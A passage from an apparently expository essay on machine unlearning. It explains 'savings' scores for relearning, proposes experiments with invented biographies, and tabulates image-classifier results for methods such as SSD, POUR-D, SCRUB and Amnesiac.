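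Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never trained on either fact needs 100 steps to learn a frequent fact and 200 to learn a rare one, while an unlearned model needs 50 and 100. The unlearned model relearns the frequent fact twice as fast as the rare one, but it saves half the steps in both cases (savings of 0.5). Frequency would then have made the fact easier to learn without leaving a stronger trace.

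Researchers could run such a test with the invented biographies. They could make a model unlearn people with many biographies and people with few until it did equally badly on both groups, on questions as well as biography sentences. They would then retrain it on some people from each group and test it on the rest. Each group would need its own control model, trained without the people in that group. To test the effect of order, they would give everyone the same number of biographies and place them early in pretraining for one group and late for the other.

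### What a savings score adds

Yong and colleagues report the numbers needed for a savings score, but for image classifiers rather than language models. They made classifiers forget one of ten classes of pictures, trained them on five pictures of that class, and counted the epochs until the classifiers recognised 90% of new pictures of it. The comparison group is ten models trained from scratch without the class. The savings below use the range of epochs in each group.

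| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Savings | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never trained on the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 0 (reference) | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 0.20 to 0.48 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | none measured | not applicable |

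The scores for SSD and POUR-D are good evidence of suppression, because these models relearned the class sooner and lost less of their other abilities while doing so. If anything, their savings are underestimates, since three of the never-trained models didn't reach the target and so don't count toward the reference.

SCRUB has the highest savings, but they are the least convincing, because a model that labels every picture as the forgotten class would also recognise that class perfectly and get 0% on all the others. Amnesiac never recovered, but its internal states on the forgotten pictures were very unlike those of a never-trained model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.09, compared with 0.80 between never-trained models. Its failure to relearn therefore looks more like blocked relearning than a return to the state before it learned the class.

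Savings, even when measured well, as in the speech model and the adoptees, show only that some knowledge survived. To call that knowledge entrenched, we would also need to know that training had acted against it and that it had weakened less than other knowledge would have. Refusal training can hardly meet these conditions, because it almost stops changing the model once the model reliably refuses. Such a model could show high savings for a rare fact as well as for a frequent one, as long as it knew both.

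Savings in the TOFU models also depended heavily on the unlearning method. The share of answers that came back ranged from 0% to 80% across the methods and settings that Song and colleagues compared. The models had learned about all the authors from the same small dataset, so how often or how early those authors appeared in training can't account for that range.
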